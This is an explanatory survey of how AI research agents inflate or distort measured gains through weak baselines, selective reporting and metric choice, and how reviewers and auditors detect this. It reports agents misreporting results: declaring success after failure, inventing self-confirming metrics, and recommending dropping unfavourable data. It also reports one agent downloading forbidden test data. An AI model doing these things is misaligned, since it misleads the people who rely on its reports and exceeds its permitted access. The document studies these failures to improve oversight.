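*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have language models write a machine-learning paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the baselines and metrics and planned the experiments, which Claude Code ran. Three of the four attempts failed.

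In all three attempts, the coding agent drifted from the plan towards something simpler. In one, the plan was to train a planning algorithm together with a model of its environment. Training was slow, and the agent hit time limits after completing only 1% of the steps. It mistook the delay for a fault and switched to a simpler, more familiar method, which it described as more efficient and in line with current research. In another attempt, the agent responded to an error in the baseline's code with a series of simplifications when it should have fixed the error. The agent also tended to make up settings for baselines as it wrote the code, without consulting the plan, so Trehan and Chopra often couldn't tell what conditions it had run them under.

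An agent can also produce a weak baseline this way, without trying to make its own method win. A baseline is somebody else's method, often with complicated code, and an agent that simplifies whatever is difficult will implement a cut-down version of it. The same habit can ruin the agent's own method, as it did here.

The fourth attempt studied a technique for detecting efforts to get round a language model's safety rules, and its result was negative. It was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers written mainly by AI. The human reviewer found the work sound but noted that the comparisons were "mostly against simple baselines" and left out stronger defences of the same type. According to Trehan and Chopra, the AI had chosen those baselines and people had approved the plan only in outline.

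Trehan and Chopra also list "overexcitement", in which an agent declares success when it has plainly failed, among the agents' recurring failures, and they had to tone down claims in the drafts. Kirgis and colleagues' agents erred the other way, but they used newer models and had AI reviewers criticising every draft, either of which could explain the difference. Trehan and Chopra's study covers four attempts, and people decided when to abandon most of the failed ones, so it is better evidence of the kinds of failure that occur than of how common they are.

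In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025), people choose the baseline, so the system cannot pick an easy one. The system receives a published paper and its code, and has to improve on the paper's method. Miyai and colleagues consider it too early to let agents choose and reproduce a baseline themselves, because agents still often fail to reproduce published results. The results still determine when the system stops, since it revises its method until it beats the baseline or reaches 50 rounds.

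If each round had a 5% chance of beating the baseline by luck, 50 independent rounds would produce at least one lucky win about 92% of the time. Real revisions build on one another, so the true figure would differ. But a system that stops at its first win will tend to overstate its gains unless somebody checks the result on a fresh test set. Miyai and colleagues say they modelled this loop on how a new student works, and many students probably do work like this. They list difficulty in interpreting results and in detecting made-up descriptions among the risks they met while developing the system.

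### Users who want a significant result

Outside research projects, the person using the agent often wants a particular answer. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta employees use to analyse A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares how they behave. The employees who run these tests usually hope the new version wins.

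The agent can't easily invent results, because ordinary software computes every number and the language model only decides which calculations to run. P-hacking is still possible, because each calculation can be legitimate in itself. Some employees asked whether there was any seven-day period in which their new version had a significant effect. In another prompt, an employee said that the results would be significant without a certain date and asked for valid reasons to remove it. Such prompts occasionally worked. In "a number of sessions", the agent itself recommended techniques such as dropping days with unfavourable readings.

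Searching for a good week raises the risk of a false positive. In a four-week test of a change that does nothing, the chance that at least one of the four separate weeks looks significant is about 19%, if the weeks are independent. Checking every seven-day stretch, such as Tuesday to Monday, raises that chance further. Daley and colleagues point out that analysts' time used to limit such searches, whereas the agent answers each new question in seconds.

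The request for valid reasons to remove a date resembles the reframed requests that got past the agents' refusals in Asher and colleagues' experiments. Daley and colleagues also note this resemblance, and they add evidence that people ask such questions at work. They don't report how often people ask them or how often the agent went along. Nearly half of all requests are only to fetch results, so p-hacking may be rare, but even a low rate could matter in a company that runs many tests.

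Daley and colleagues now check completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, and for data removed or tests extended after someone had seen the results. They let people explore the data freely when looking for a fault, but want product launch decisions to rest on a metric and duration chosen before the test began.

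## How these choices bias a measurement of research ability

The obvious way to compare two agents, or to judge how close agents are to doing a researcher's job, is to measure how much their methods improve on existing ones. An agent that chooses its own comparisons influences this measurement, and simple statistics show by how much and in which direction.

### What a reported gain consists of

When an agent reports that its method beats a baseline by a certain number of points, the figure is the sum of three quantities:

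reported gain = true gain + baseline shortfall + selection gain

The true gain is the method's average score minus that of a strong, well-tuned baseline. The baseline shortfall is how far the baseline the agent ran scores below the strong one. The selection gain is how much better the reported comparison looks than the average of all the comparisons the agent ran.

In the skin-mark example, the agent's method averaged 93.1% accuracy over five seeds, ordinary training averaged 91.4%, and the tuned published method scored 93.6%. If the agent compared its best seed, at 94.3%, with ordinary training, it would claim a gain of 2.9 points. The true gain is −0.5 points, the difference between the agent's average and the tuned method's score. Using the weaker baseline adds 2.2 points to the claimed gain, and reporting the best seed instead of the average adds 1.2.

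The shortfall can be much larger than that in real experiments. In *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026), a new pipeline scored about 0.97 on a dataset of sound recordings, and an untuned linear model scored 0.55. A simple method with automatic tuning scored about 0.90, so about 35 of the pipeline's 42 points of apparent gain were baseline shortfall. In an earlier version of the analysis, the pipeline had seemed to "rescue" three datasets with gains of around 41 points each, but no datasets remained in that category once the baselines were strong.

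A speed-up can be split in the same way as a score gain, except that its parts multiply instead of adding. In *AutoTuneBench*, Chen (2026) describes language-model agents that speed up the software that language models run on. The best version of one routine was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the baseline the search actually started from. The choice of baseline therefore contributed a factor of about 5.2, compared with 2.03 from the agent's work.

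Human researchers also report scores for existing methods that are lower than the best published ones, often because they copy an old score. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) compared the scores that papers give for existing methods with the scores other papers had already published for the same methods. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method had a significantly better published score. This probably overstates the problem a little, since a paper with many baselines counts if even one score is low, and the best published score for a method may be partly due to luck. The rate was lower for a group of datasets whose maintainers keep a public list of the best results.

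### The best of several noisy scores

An agent can get a selection gain even if none of its comparisons is really better than the others. Suppose two methods have the same true score. Each measured score is the true score plus a chance error, for example because the test set contains many photographs that one method handles well. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. Over many repetitions, the average equals the true score, so picking the higher score adds half the average distance. If the errors are normally distributed, that is 0.56 standard deviations.

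The excess grows with the number of scores, though more and more slowly:

| Number of equally good scores | Excess of the best score, independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 0.84 |

These figures are in standard deviations of the error in a single score. If a method's true accuracy is 80% and the test set has 1,000 examples, one standard deviation is about 1.3 points, so the best of 20 independent scores would be about 2.4 points too high.

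Scores on the same test set share some of their error. For example, an unusually hard test set lowers every score by a similar amount. Picking the best score inflates the result only through the error that differs between scores. If the errors have correlation ρ, this part has a standard deviation √(1 − ρ) times that of the total error, and the expected excess shrinks by the same factor.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much of their error candidates share. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, generating four candidates per round, and kept the candidate that scored best on a small set of examples. Between 44% and 60% of the variance in a candidate's error was unique to that candidate, and the rest was shared. The errors of any two candidates therefore had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.56, which makes the excess in the winning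 score about a quarter to a third smaller than it would be if the errors were independent.

The excess also shrinks when the candidates really differ in quality, because the winner then wins partly on merit. Let e be the standard deviation of each candidate's own error, s the standard deviation of the true scores, and m the figure from the independent column of the table. Hu and Tang's formula then gives:

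selection gain = m × e² / √(s² + e²)

If the true differences are as large as the errors, the selection gain is 71% of what it would be for equally good candidates.

Even a single attempt can produce a bias if the agent reports only successes. A change that makes a method worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that in those cases the measured effect is on average 1.53 standard deviations too high, so the harmful change appears to help by about half a standard deviation.

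In Hu and Tang's main experiments, the final score on the examples used for selection was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen examples when there were 16 selection examples, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. They also tested GEPA, an existing program that improves prompts. Starting from its own best version and using 16 examples, GEPA reported gains of 25.0 points on two text-sorting tasks, where the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. When GEPA's scores were badly inflated, the excess was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicts, partly because GEPA reuses the same examples to build its pool of candidates. Hu and Tang tested only instructions for short text tasks, not agents that write code or run experiments.

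Choosing the attempt with the best score is still useful, but reporting that same score as the result is a mistake. *OWE-Bench* (2026) scored agents' engineering work on cases the agents had received and on hidden ones. The average score was 17.6 points higher on the visible cases, perhaps because the agents had fitted their work to them. Yet choosing the attempt with the best visible score gained 6.4 points on the hidden cases over a random choice, about half the gain from a perfect choice.

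This mistake biases any comparison with a method that had only one attempt. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that reporting the best score from a search over prompts can change whether a tuned prompt appears to beat the default one. The default prompt went through no search, so its score isn't inflated in this way.

An excess of a point or two matters because the improvements researchers claim often aren't much larger. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected headline improvements from papers that use a language model as a judge. Among the 60 that it could convert to a scale from 0 to 5, the median was 0.28 points, about the size of the measurement error. Picking the best of a few comparisons could produce a gain that large even without a real improvement.

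### How often a useless method wins

If a single test has a probability α of giving a false positive, the probability of at least one false positive in k independent tests is:

1 − (1 − α)^k

At the conventional 5% threshold, this formula gives 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 64% for 20. It also gives the earlier figures for 30 tests and for 50 rounds of revision.

Many machine-learning papers don't test for significance and count any higher score as a win. If an agent's method is exactly as good as the baseline, it will beat the baseline half the time on one metric fixed in advance, so the false-positive rate α is 50%. If the agent can choose afterwards among five independent metrics, its method will beat the baseline on at least one of them 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), so the agent can nearly always report an improvement that isn't real without falsifying any results.

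Metrics calculated from the same predictions tend to rise and fall together, so it is unrealistic to treat them as independent. With five metrics correlated at 0.5, the agent's chance of winning on at least one is the same as if it ran its method five times and compared each run with a single run of an equally good baseline. Those five differences correlate at 0.5 because they share the luck of the one baseline run. The agent loses all five comparisons only if the baseline run is the best of the six, which happens one time in six, so it wins at least once 83% of the time. The figure is 71% with a correlation of 0.8 and 65% with 0.9. It would fall to 50% only if the metrics were identical.

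An agent should therefore benefit more from chance by switching datasets than by switching metrics, since results on separate datasets share less error. Metrics can also disagree for reasons other than chance. On the skin photographs, accuracy and balanced accuracy led to opposite conclusions because the agent's method did poorly on the rare cancerous marks. The two metrics would still disagree on a test set of a million photographs. A larger test set reduces the gain from selecting lucky results, but not the gain from choosing a metric that gives little weight to a method's weakness.

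An agent can also invent a metric that is certain to support its claim. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a project by the model GLM-5.2, which claimed that a classroom exercise about planning an ideal city can reveal misconceptions about geography. Its evidence was a score of 0.71, where guessing would score 0.5. The agent had calculated the score on data from its own simulation, in which it had set the strength of the effect by hand. In its own review, the agent admitted that the simulation "can always 'win' and never refutes itself", but the headline still relied on the score. The formulas don't apply here, because the agent didn't need luck to get a high score.

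### When the measuring tool is also a choice

Agents increasingly use language models to grade outputs or label data, so they must choose a model and write a prompt. Social scientists make the same choices when they use language models to label texts, for example to decide whether sentences in a party manifesto are economically right-wing. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how much results depend on these choices. They replicated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos.

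For each hypothesis, Baumann and colleagues ran the same test on human labels and on the models' labels. If the human labels showed no significant difference, they treated the hypothesis as having no true effect. For 94.4% of these hypotheses, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. Where the human labels did show an effect, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of hypotheses, and at least one reversed its direction for 68.3%. Using only the seven best models, which a reviewer would consider sound practice, lowered the 94.4% to 69.7%.

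A single combination gave a false effect for 26% to 33% of the hypotheses with no true effect, depending on the model, far above the 5% expected from a significance test. The models' errors aren't random, so they can create a difference between two groups of texts. If the 90 or more combinations per task had made independent errors at this rate, they would have produced a false effect for practically every such hypothesis. About eight independent attempts would give the observed 94.4%. This calculation is rough, because some hypotheses are much easier to get wrong than others, but it suggests that a long list of prompts and models offers fewer independent alternatives than it seems to.

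The human labels are an imperfect standard, as Baumann and colleagues acknowledge. A hypothesis that just missed significance with human labels counts as having no effect, and the false positive rate was highest in such borderline cases, at close to 70%. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and better ones may make fewer errors.

Baumann and colleagues also calculated the risk of a wrong conclusion for a researcher who picks a reasonable combination without looking at the results. It averaged 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, and missed effects were more common than invented ones. So even an arbitrary choice is risky, and a researcher who chooses based on the results can support almost any conclusion.

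### Noise, upward bias and downward bias

Agents' choices don't all push the measurement in the same direction, and arbitrary ones just add noise. Agent Laboratory, for example, took the first four datasets from a shuffled list, so its choice was unrelated to their difficulty. If a method's gain varied between datasets with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average over four datasets drawn at random from 20 would typically differ from the average over all 20 by about 1.4 points, and would be too high as often as too low.

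The computer an agent uses can have the same effect. Chen compared one configuration with a baseline on each of two machines of the same hardware model. The configuration was 17.4% faster than the baseline on one machine and 0.5% faster on the other. Two agents could each honestly report one of these results and appear to differ greatly in skill.

Noise averages out over many projects, but it remains a problem in any single one. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions of an instruction on 64 unseen examples removed the average bias from the reported gains. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, as large as a typical gain.

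Selecting by test score, as The AI Scientist v2 did, biases the result upwards. Uneven tuning does too, even without selection, because a baseline left at its default settings nearly always scores lower than it would if tuned. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) add in *Position* that human researchers often know their own method much better than its competitors. They also argue that most experimental work in machine learning is exploratory but is presented as hypothesis testing. Trying five metrics and noticing that one looks promising is a reasonable way to explore, as long as a fresh test on that metric follows.

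Giving up too early biases the result downwards. In the earlier example, an agent that tested a real gain of 1.7 points on 200 photographs per method had only about one chance in ten of a significant result, because a difference had to reach about 5.2 points to be significant. If nine in ten such agents abandoned the idea and the tenth published, the published gain would be 6.5 points on average, nearly four times the real gain. An evaluator who counted the abandoned ideas as zero would calculate an average gain of 0.6 points, little more than a third of the real gain.

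Whether the 0.6 is an underestimate depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. It is too low as a measure of how good the agents' ideas are, but abandoning a good idea after a weak test is a failure of research, and a measure of research ability should penalise it. When their agents settled too quickly on an approach, Kirgis and colleagues treated this as a research failure and called it a lack of creativity and judgement. Some of their co-authors saw failures of logic in the same logs, or a tendency to get locked into a belief. A weak baseline has the opposite effect, because it is bad research that raises the agent's score.

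### Rankings and thresholds

These biases can make one of two equally able agents look better than the other. Suppose both invent methods of the same quality, but one tests its method on a single comparison fixed in advance, while the other tries five independent comparisons and reports the best. On any one research question, the second agent has a five in six chance of reporting the larger gain.

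Evaluators usually deal with unreliable scores by adding more questions. This works if the agents choose arbitrarily, but here it makes matters worse, because averaging reduces the noise and leaves the bias. With ten questions, the second agent's average gain will be higher more than 99% of the time, and the evaluator would probably treat this consistent lead as strong evidence of greater ability.

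Evaluators can introduce a similar bias themselves. *ResearchGym* (2026) fixes the metrics and baselines, but one of its scores is the agent's best result over several runs, which is meant to show the most the agent can do. If one agent has five runs and another has 20, the second will usually score higher even if they are equally able.

A pass threshold can turn a small bias on each question into a large error in the overall result. Suppose an evaluator calls an agent a competent researcher if its methods beat the baseline on at least eight of ten questions. An agent whose methods are only as good as the baseline would pass 5.5% of the time with a fixed metric. If it can report the best of five metrics that correlate at 0.8, it beats the baseline on each question 71% of the time and passes 41% of the time. With five independent metrics, it almost always passes.

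An agent that really improves on the baseline by 1.7 points on every question will claim success on only about one question in ten if it tests each method on 200 photographs and counts only significant gains as successes. It will almost never pass the threshold, though the useless agent often would.

These calculations assume that the evaluator believes whatever the paper claims. Expert graders like those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues would catch some bad comparisons. Which error matters more also depends on the purpose of the threshold. If passing it triggers safety precautions, missing an able agent is the dangerous error. If it is used to forecast when agents could take over research, inflated scores would make that date seem closer than it is.

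A statistical significance threshold may be especially easy to distort. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposite beliefs about immigration differed less in their estimated effects than human researchers with opposing views did. But the gap in the agents' test statistics, which determine significance, was about nine times as large as the human researchers' gap. An evaluator who checked only whether each result was significant would have seen much more disagreement than one who compared effect sizes.

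### The same agent with fixed and self-chosen comparisons

The most direct way to measure the bias would be to score an agent's work once with the comparisons it chose and once with comparisons the evaluators fixed in advance. No published study seems to have done this for research agents on open-ended tasks, so the size of the bias in practice is unknown. The calculations above only show what it could be.

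Several studies come close to comparing an agent's score with and without the freedom to make these choices. When Miao and colleagues fixed the quantity that their agents had to estimate, the gap between agents with opposite beliefs remained, which suggests that fixing one choice isn't enough if the others stay free. But that gap is between agents with different beliefs, so it doesn't measure how much the freedom to choose changes an agent's score. *OWE-Bench* scored the same work on two sets of cases, but the evaluators supplied both.

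*EvalResearchBench* (2026) gives agents a limited budget to build a test that scores and ranks AI models the way an established benchmark does. The evaluators then freeze the test and compare its results with benchmarks that the agent has not seen. This shows how well an agent can measure the work of others when it has nothing to gain from a particular result, but it may measure its own work differently.

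Evaluators could get a first estimate without running new projects, because the code for the 117 agent-written computer-science papers is public. They could compare each finished method with a well-tuned baseline, on data and a metric they chose beforehand. Apart from noise, the difference between the reported gain and the new one would be the baseline shortfall and selection gain combined. This estimate would miss the downward bias, though, because an agent that abandons a good idea leaves no finished method to test.

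## How well reviewers and automated checks detect unfair comparisons

An inflated gain does little damage if a reviewer notices the weak baseline or missing runs and discounts the result. Noticing them depends first on what the reviewer can see. In a manuscript-only review, the reviewer reads only the finished paper, while an artifact-aware review also gives them access to the code, trace log and result files.

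Two rates describe a reviewer's skill at spotting a particular flaw. The hit rate is the share of projects with the flaw that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of projects without it that the reviewer flags. A reviewer who decided by flipping a coin would average 50% on both.

### Reading the paper or reading the logs

Luo and colleagues built an automated checker to measure how much the files help. The checker gives a research agent's project to a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answers yes or no to whether the project contains one particular flaw and gives a reason. Each of the four flaws from their earlier experiments has its own prompt, with rules for finding it. The model checks the choice of benchmarks by comparing the research question with the difficulty and coverage of the datasets. For metrics, it looks for scores that the agent left out,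 replaced or misinterpreted. For selective reporting, it compares the results in the paper with everything else the agent ran.

For each flaw, Luo and colleagues collected and hand-labelled 200 projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, half of which had the flaw. The checker judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, trace logs and code.

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper only | Hits / false alarms | Accuracy, with logs and code | Hits / false alarms |
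|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 67% / 52% | 72.5% | 87% / 42% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 42% / 44% | 73.5% | 76% / 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 32% / 25% | 70.0% | 67% / 27% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 47% / 56% | 80.0% | 83% / 22% |
| All four | 51.4% | 47% / 44% | 74.0% | 78% / 30% |

The checker was right 51.4% of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as chance, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code. For selective reporting, the hit rate doubled, which makes sense because the logs list unfavourable runs that the paper leaves out. Detection improved least for the choice of benchmarks, probably because the paper already names the datasets. The checker also raised the most false alarms in this category, since deciding whether a dataset is too easy takes judgement even with all the files.

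Luo and colleagues report p-values below one in ten million for all four improvements. For the choice of benchmarks, however, their accuracies give a p-value of about 0.002 (a rise from 115 to 145 correct answers out of 200), which is still good evidence that the files help.

A bigger reservation is that some of the flaws were artificial. The two agents rarely or never trained on test data or misused metrics, so Luo and colleagues added those flaws to finished projects by hand. For example, they changed an agent's code so that the training set included the test set, then edited the logs to match. The files were therefore certain to contain evidence of the flaw, which may be why the checker did best on it. An agent that only tuned its method on the test set could leave much less evidence, and Luo and colleagues warn that their checks may miss subtle misuse or anything that isn't logged.

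The test also used equal numbers of flawed and sound projects. If b is the share of papers with a flaw, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of flags that are right = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers are flawed. With a hit rate of 78.3% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, the checker would flag 78 of the flawed papers and 270 of the 900 sound ones. Only 78 of the 348 flags, or about 22%, would be correct. That share would rise to 47% if a quarter of the papers were flawed, and to 72% if half were.

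A pass from the checker is more reliable than a flag. In the example with 100 flawed papers, the checker passes 652 papers, and only 22 (3%) are flawed. An evaluator could therefore use the checker to decide which papers people should read closely, but not to reject papers automatically.

Running several checks on each paper increases the chance of a false alarm. If the four checks' errors were independent, about 77% of papers with none of the four flaws would get at least one flag. A newer model might do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, inexpensive model from May 2025.

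### Scores from reviewers who can open the files

Evaluators of research agents often ask for an overall grade and don't ask about specific flaws. Zhang and colleagues graded their 117 agent-written papers with and without access to the files. The manuscript-only grades came from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads a paper and scores it on the ICLR conference's 0-to-10 scale. The system also scored 100 papers that ICLR accepted in 2025 and 100 that ICLR rejected.

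On this measure, Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 that Zhang and colleagues calculate for the average human submission. Codex's papers averaged 4.93 and Kimi Code's 4.24.

This is weak evidence that an agent's paper is as good as a person's, because the AI reviewer could barely tell accepted human papers from rejected ones. It gave accepted papers an average score of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, while ICLR's own reviewers had separated the same papers by 1.52 points. That comparison is a little unfair to the AI reviewer, because ICLR relies on its reviewers' scores when it decides what to accept, and a second panel of people wouldn't have matched those decisions so closely. Even so, given how widely the AI reviewer's scores vary, it would rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60% of the time.

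For the artifact-aware review, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each review all 117 papers with read-only access to the authoring agent's files. The reviewers had to compare every number in a paper's tables with the results file and check that the logs showed real training runs and that the code implemented the method in the paper. They also had to assess whether the paper had at least two meaningful baselines and whether every method had the same data and computing budget.

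| Average score (0 to 10) | Manuscript-only | Artifact-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 |

All three averages fell, and Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappeared. This fits the results of human inspection of the same projects, which found that Claude Code's papers were inconsistent with their own files much more often than Codex's were.

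Some of the drop probably has other causes. The two reviews used different AI systems, and the artifact-aware reviewers had strict instructions to treat a number that didn't match the results file as grounds for rejection. Each paper's reviewers also included the agent that had written it. Human researchers' papers don't always match their code either, but no human papers went through the artifact-aware review, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen.

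The two reviews also disagreed about which topics the agents handled well. On topics that needed a GPU, Codex and Kimi Code got higher manuscript-only scores than on other topics, but all three agents got lower artifact-aware scores (only slightly lower for Codex). Zhang and colleagues explain that in established fields such as computer vision, agents can write polished papers with plenty of figures and familiar baselines, but the experiments are harder to run correctly. If that's right, manuscript-only reviewers will give the highest scores on the topics where the experiments are least reliable.

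According to Zhang and colleagues, both kinds of AI review gave credit for honesty about negative results, which human reviewers would not count as a strength. Such reviews could favour an agent that answers criticism by adding caveats over one that runs the missing comparison. The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues mostly added caveats.

Average scores don't show how often the artifact-aware reviewers noticed a particular fault, such as a baseline that the agent planned but never ran. Zhang and colleagues have released all 351 reviews and their own inspection results, so other researchers could work this out.

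### Checking a report claim by claim

*DiscoveryAgent* tested how well AI auditors do a narrower job, checking each claim in an agent's report against the evidence in its log. Three research agents built classifiers for stars whose brightness varies, and the researchers took 50 claims from each agent's final report. They falsified 25 of each 50 using a fixed set of eight kinds of change, such as altering a number, exaggerating an effect, deleting a caveat, or misdescribing the method, the validation procedure or the sample size. An auditor with the agent's files then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers repeated this with five different selections of claims to falsify.

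On the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, a perfect auditor gets 1 and one that flagged every claim in this test would get 0.67. As the auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the log from the developers' own agent and 0.268 with only the report. The second score was probably so low because the auditor seldom called a claim false without evidence against it.

Auditors did worse on the other two agents' files, especially when they ran on smaller models. The developers attribute this to how the files are organised. Their own agent saves a record of every step, with summaries that link results to the analyses behind them. The other agents leave notebooks or a working folder in which the evidence is hard to find.

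One of the missed errors hid a choice that biases comparisons. A report had originally warned that the agent used the same validation set to choose its model and to measure its final performance. The developers deleted the warning, and all three auditors who checked that claim missed the deletion. The evidence was in the files but scattered across several experiments.

The 0.965 comes from people testing their own product, on reports in which half the claims were false. It also measures only whether a report agrees with the log. If an agent left the competing method at default settings and said so in its paper, the claim would match the log and the auditor should mark it as supported.

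The developers also inserted 36 errors into an agent-written paper and gave eight people an hour to find them. Four had the paper and its code but no AI tools. The other four also had the agent's log and an AI auditor that could answer questions about it. The first group found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each. The second found 3.5, still only about a tenth of the total. The groups were small, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the log and the auditor because the second group had both.

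Audits of real projects found problems that nobody had planted. One audit showed that the developers' agent had downloaded the test data for a protein task despite instructions not to, and identified the round in which it did so. The developers resumed from the saved state before that round, with tighter restrictions. The biologist who worked with the agent also noticed that it often ran many statistical tests and emphasised the ones that passed a strict threshold, when it should have presented the work as exploratory.

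### Judging a design before anyone runs it

Unfair comparisons are easiest to object to before the experiment is run. *Tampered ML* tests whether language models can spot flaws at this stage, using pairs of experiment plans that differ by one planted flaw. The sound plans come from 981 highly rated papers at three leading machine-learning conferences. For each pair, a language model wrote up a published experiment as a proposal of about 1,000 words, thought of a flaw, and edited the proposal to include it, typically changing about 2% of the text. Other models checked that the flaw would change the experiment and that the wording didn't give it away.

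The model under test sees a pair of plans and picks the one it judges sounder, then does so again with the order reversed. It gets credit only if it is right both times, and guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On 1,858 pairs, Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but it declined to answer 7.8% of all pairs.

Two of the benchmark's categories of flaw match the choices that make agents' results misleading. In an "unfair comparison", one method gets more tuning, more information, a stronger prompt or a more favourable scoring rule than another. In a "measurement mismatch", the metric or baseline doesn't fit the claim, as when accuracy on mostly harmless skin marks is used to measure the ability to find cancer. A chart shows the benchmark's results by category, but without exact figures. Stronger models generally did better in every category, though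 the pattern was less clear among the very best. The 77.9% is an average over many kinds of flaw, so the rate for unfair comparisons may be higher or lower.

The order of the plans mattered a lot for some models. Claude Opus 4.6 judged 871 of the 1,858 pairs (47%) correctly in one order but not the other. When a model was right in only one order, the sound plan often came first in that order. Even on pairs they got right both times, several models reasoned longer and were less confident when the sound plan came second. The researchers don't have a clear explanation. Evaluators who use such a judge should ask it twice, with the order reversed, and treat a changed answer as a sign that its judgment on that pair is unreliable.

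In their explanations, the models often noticed the flaw and then excused it. One model pointed out that the flawed plan leaked some information the method shouldn't have had, but preferred that plan because it disclosed the leak, while the sound plan left the procedure unspecified. Another chose a flawed plan partly because it followed common practice in the field. This preference could be a serious problem for judging baselines, because many human researchers tune their own method but copy the baseline's settings from an earlier paper, and a judge that treats common practice as good practice will approve of that comparison.

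The 77.9% is hard to interpret as an absolute level of skill. Before calculating the scores, the researchers removed pairs that a group of models had solved in both orders. This left the harder flaws, so the models would have scored higher on the full set. But the filter also tends to keep bad questions, in which the "flawed" plan is really a reasonable alternative. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs. They accepted as valid 66% of the pairs that three strong models had all missed and 93% of the pairs that at least two of the three had solved. The researchers estimate that 86% of the whole benchmark is valid, so some of the answers counted against Opus 5 may be reasonable.

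The reviewers also had to choose the sound plan in each pair, with the differences highlighted, before learning which was flawed. They chose correctly in 123 of the 210 pairs (59%). The sample deliberately included many of the hardest and most doubtful pairs, so this isn't a fair measure of human ability, but it suggests that people would find the task difficult too.

When models scored each plan separately from 0 to 100, every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when it compared the sound and flawed plans directly. Opus 5 gave the sound plan the higher score 68.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The results from separate scoring are probably closer to how well a 2026 model would review an agent's plan, because a real plan has no flawless version to compare it with.

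Models did better on the harder pairs when they were told that one plan contained a flaw, and better still when they were told the type of flaw. An evaluator can't know in advance whether a real plan has a flaw, but can ask specific questions, such as whether every method gets the same amount of tuning. These questions may provide some of the same benefit, though they will probably also produce more false alarms.

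### Rebuilding the baseline

An evaluator who suspects a weak baseline can build a better one and see how it scores, instead of judging from a description. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues did this by hand for recommender systems, which took a lot of work for each paper. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* tests whether a language model can build the baselines.

The researchers took 36 prediction tasks from studies published since 2024 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that each introduced a new deep-learning method. For each task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data and the test inputs without the answers. It wrote one script, which could run for up to 30 minutes without a GPU, an internet connection or a pretrained model. A program that the model could not access then scored the predictions with the original study's metric. The researchers ran each task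 five times and took the median, which avoids the bias of reporting the best attempt.

Across the 36 tasks, the new baseline recovered a median of 95.5% of the deep-learning method's gain over a trivial predictor, and a mean of 85.7%. It matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks. The baselines were "simple" only in a loose sense, because the prompt asked for a reasonable baseline and some of the scripts trained neural networks. All of them used far less computing than deep learning often does.

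When a simpler method matches a published one, readers shouldn't credit the published method with the gain. But the match doesn't prove that the original comparison was unfair. The study may have reported that simpler methods came close, or its contribution may lie elsewhere. In some cases, the researchers who tried to match the method also couldn't reconstruct the original task exactly.

A low score for the rebuilt baseline is harder to interpret, because the deep-learning method may be much better or Opus 5 may have built a poor baseline. On six tasks, the baseline recovered less than half of the gain. All six required the model to work from raw sequences, molecular structures or atomic coordinates, although it did well on some other tasks of this kind. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions, and counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6%. The check can expose a weak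 baseline, but a rebuilt baseline that fails to beat the published method doesn't show that the paper's own baselines were strong.

For most tasks, the model could also read the published score in the task notes, which gave it a target, but this probably didn't matter much. On a smaller set of nine tasks, the researchers replaced the notes with a bare description of the data, and the median share recovered was 88% with the full paper and 82% or 83% without it.

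The method would suit an evaluation of research agents, because the agent's data and code are already in its project folder and an attempt takes half an hour of computing. A task like the skin photographs would need more computing, since a good baseline probably requires a GPU. The method works only for tasks with a score to beat, so it couldn't have helped with the personality study that Kirgis and colleagues set their agents, where the main dispute was over what to measure.

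### Which bad choices get through

No published study seems to have tested all of these methods on the same flaws, but the way each one works limits what it can find. The table applies them to choices that the skin-mark agent might make.

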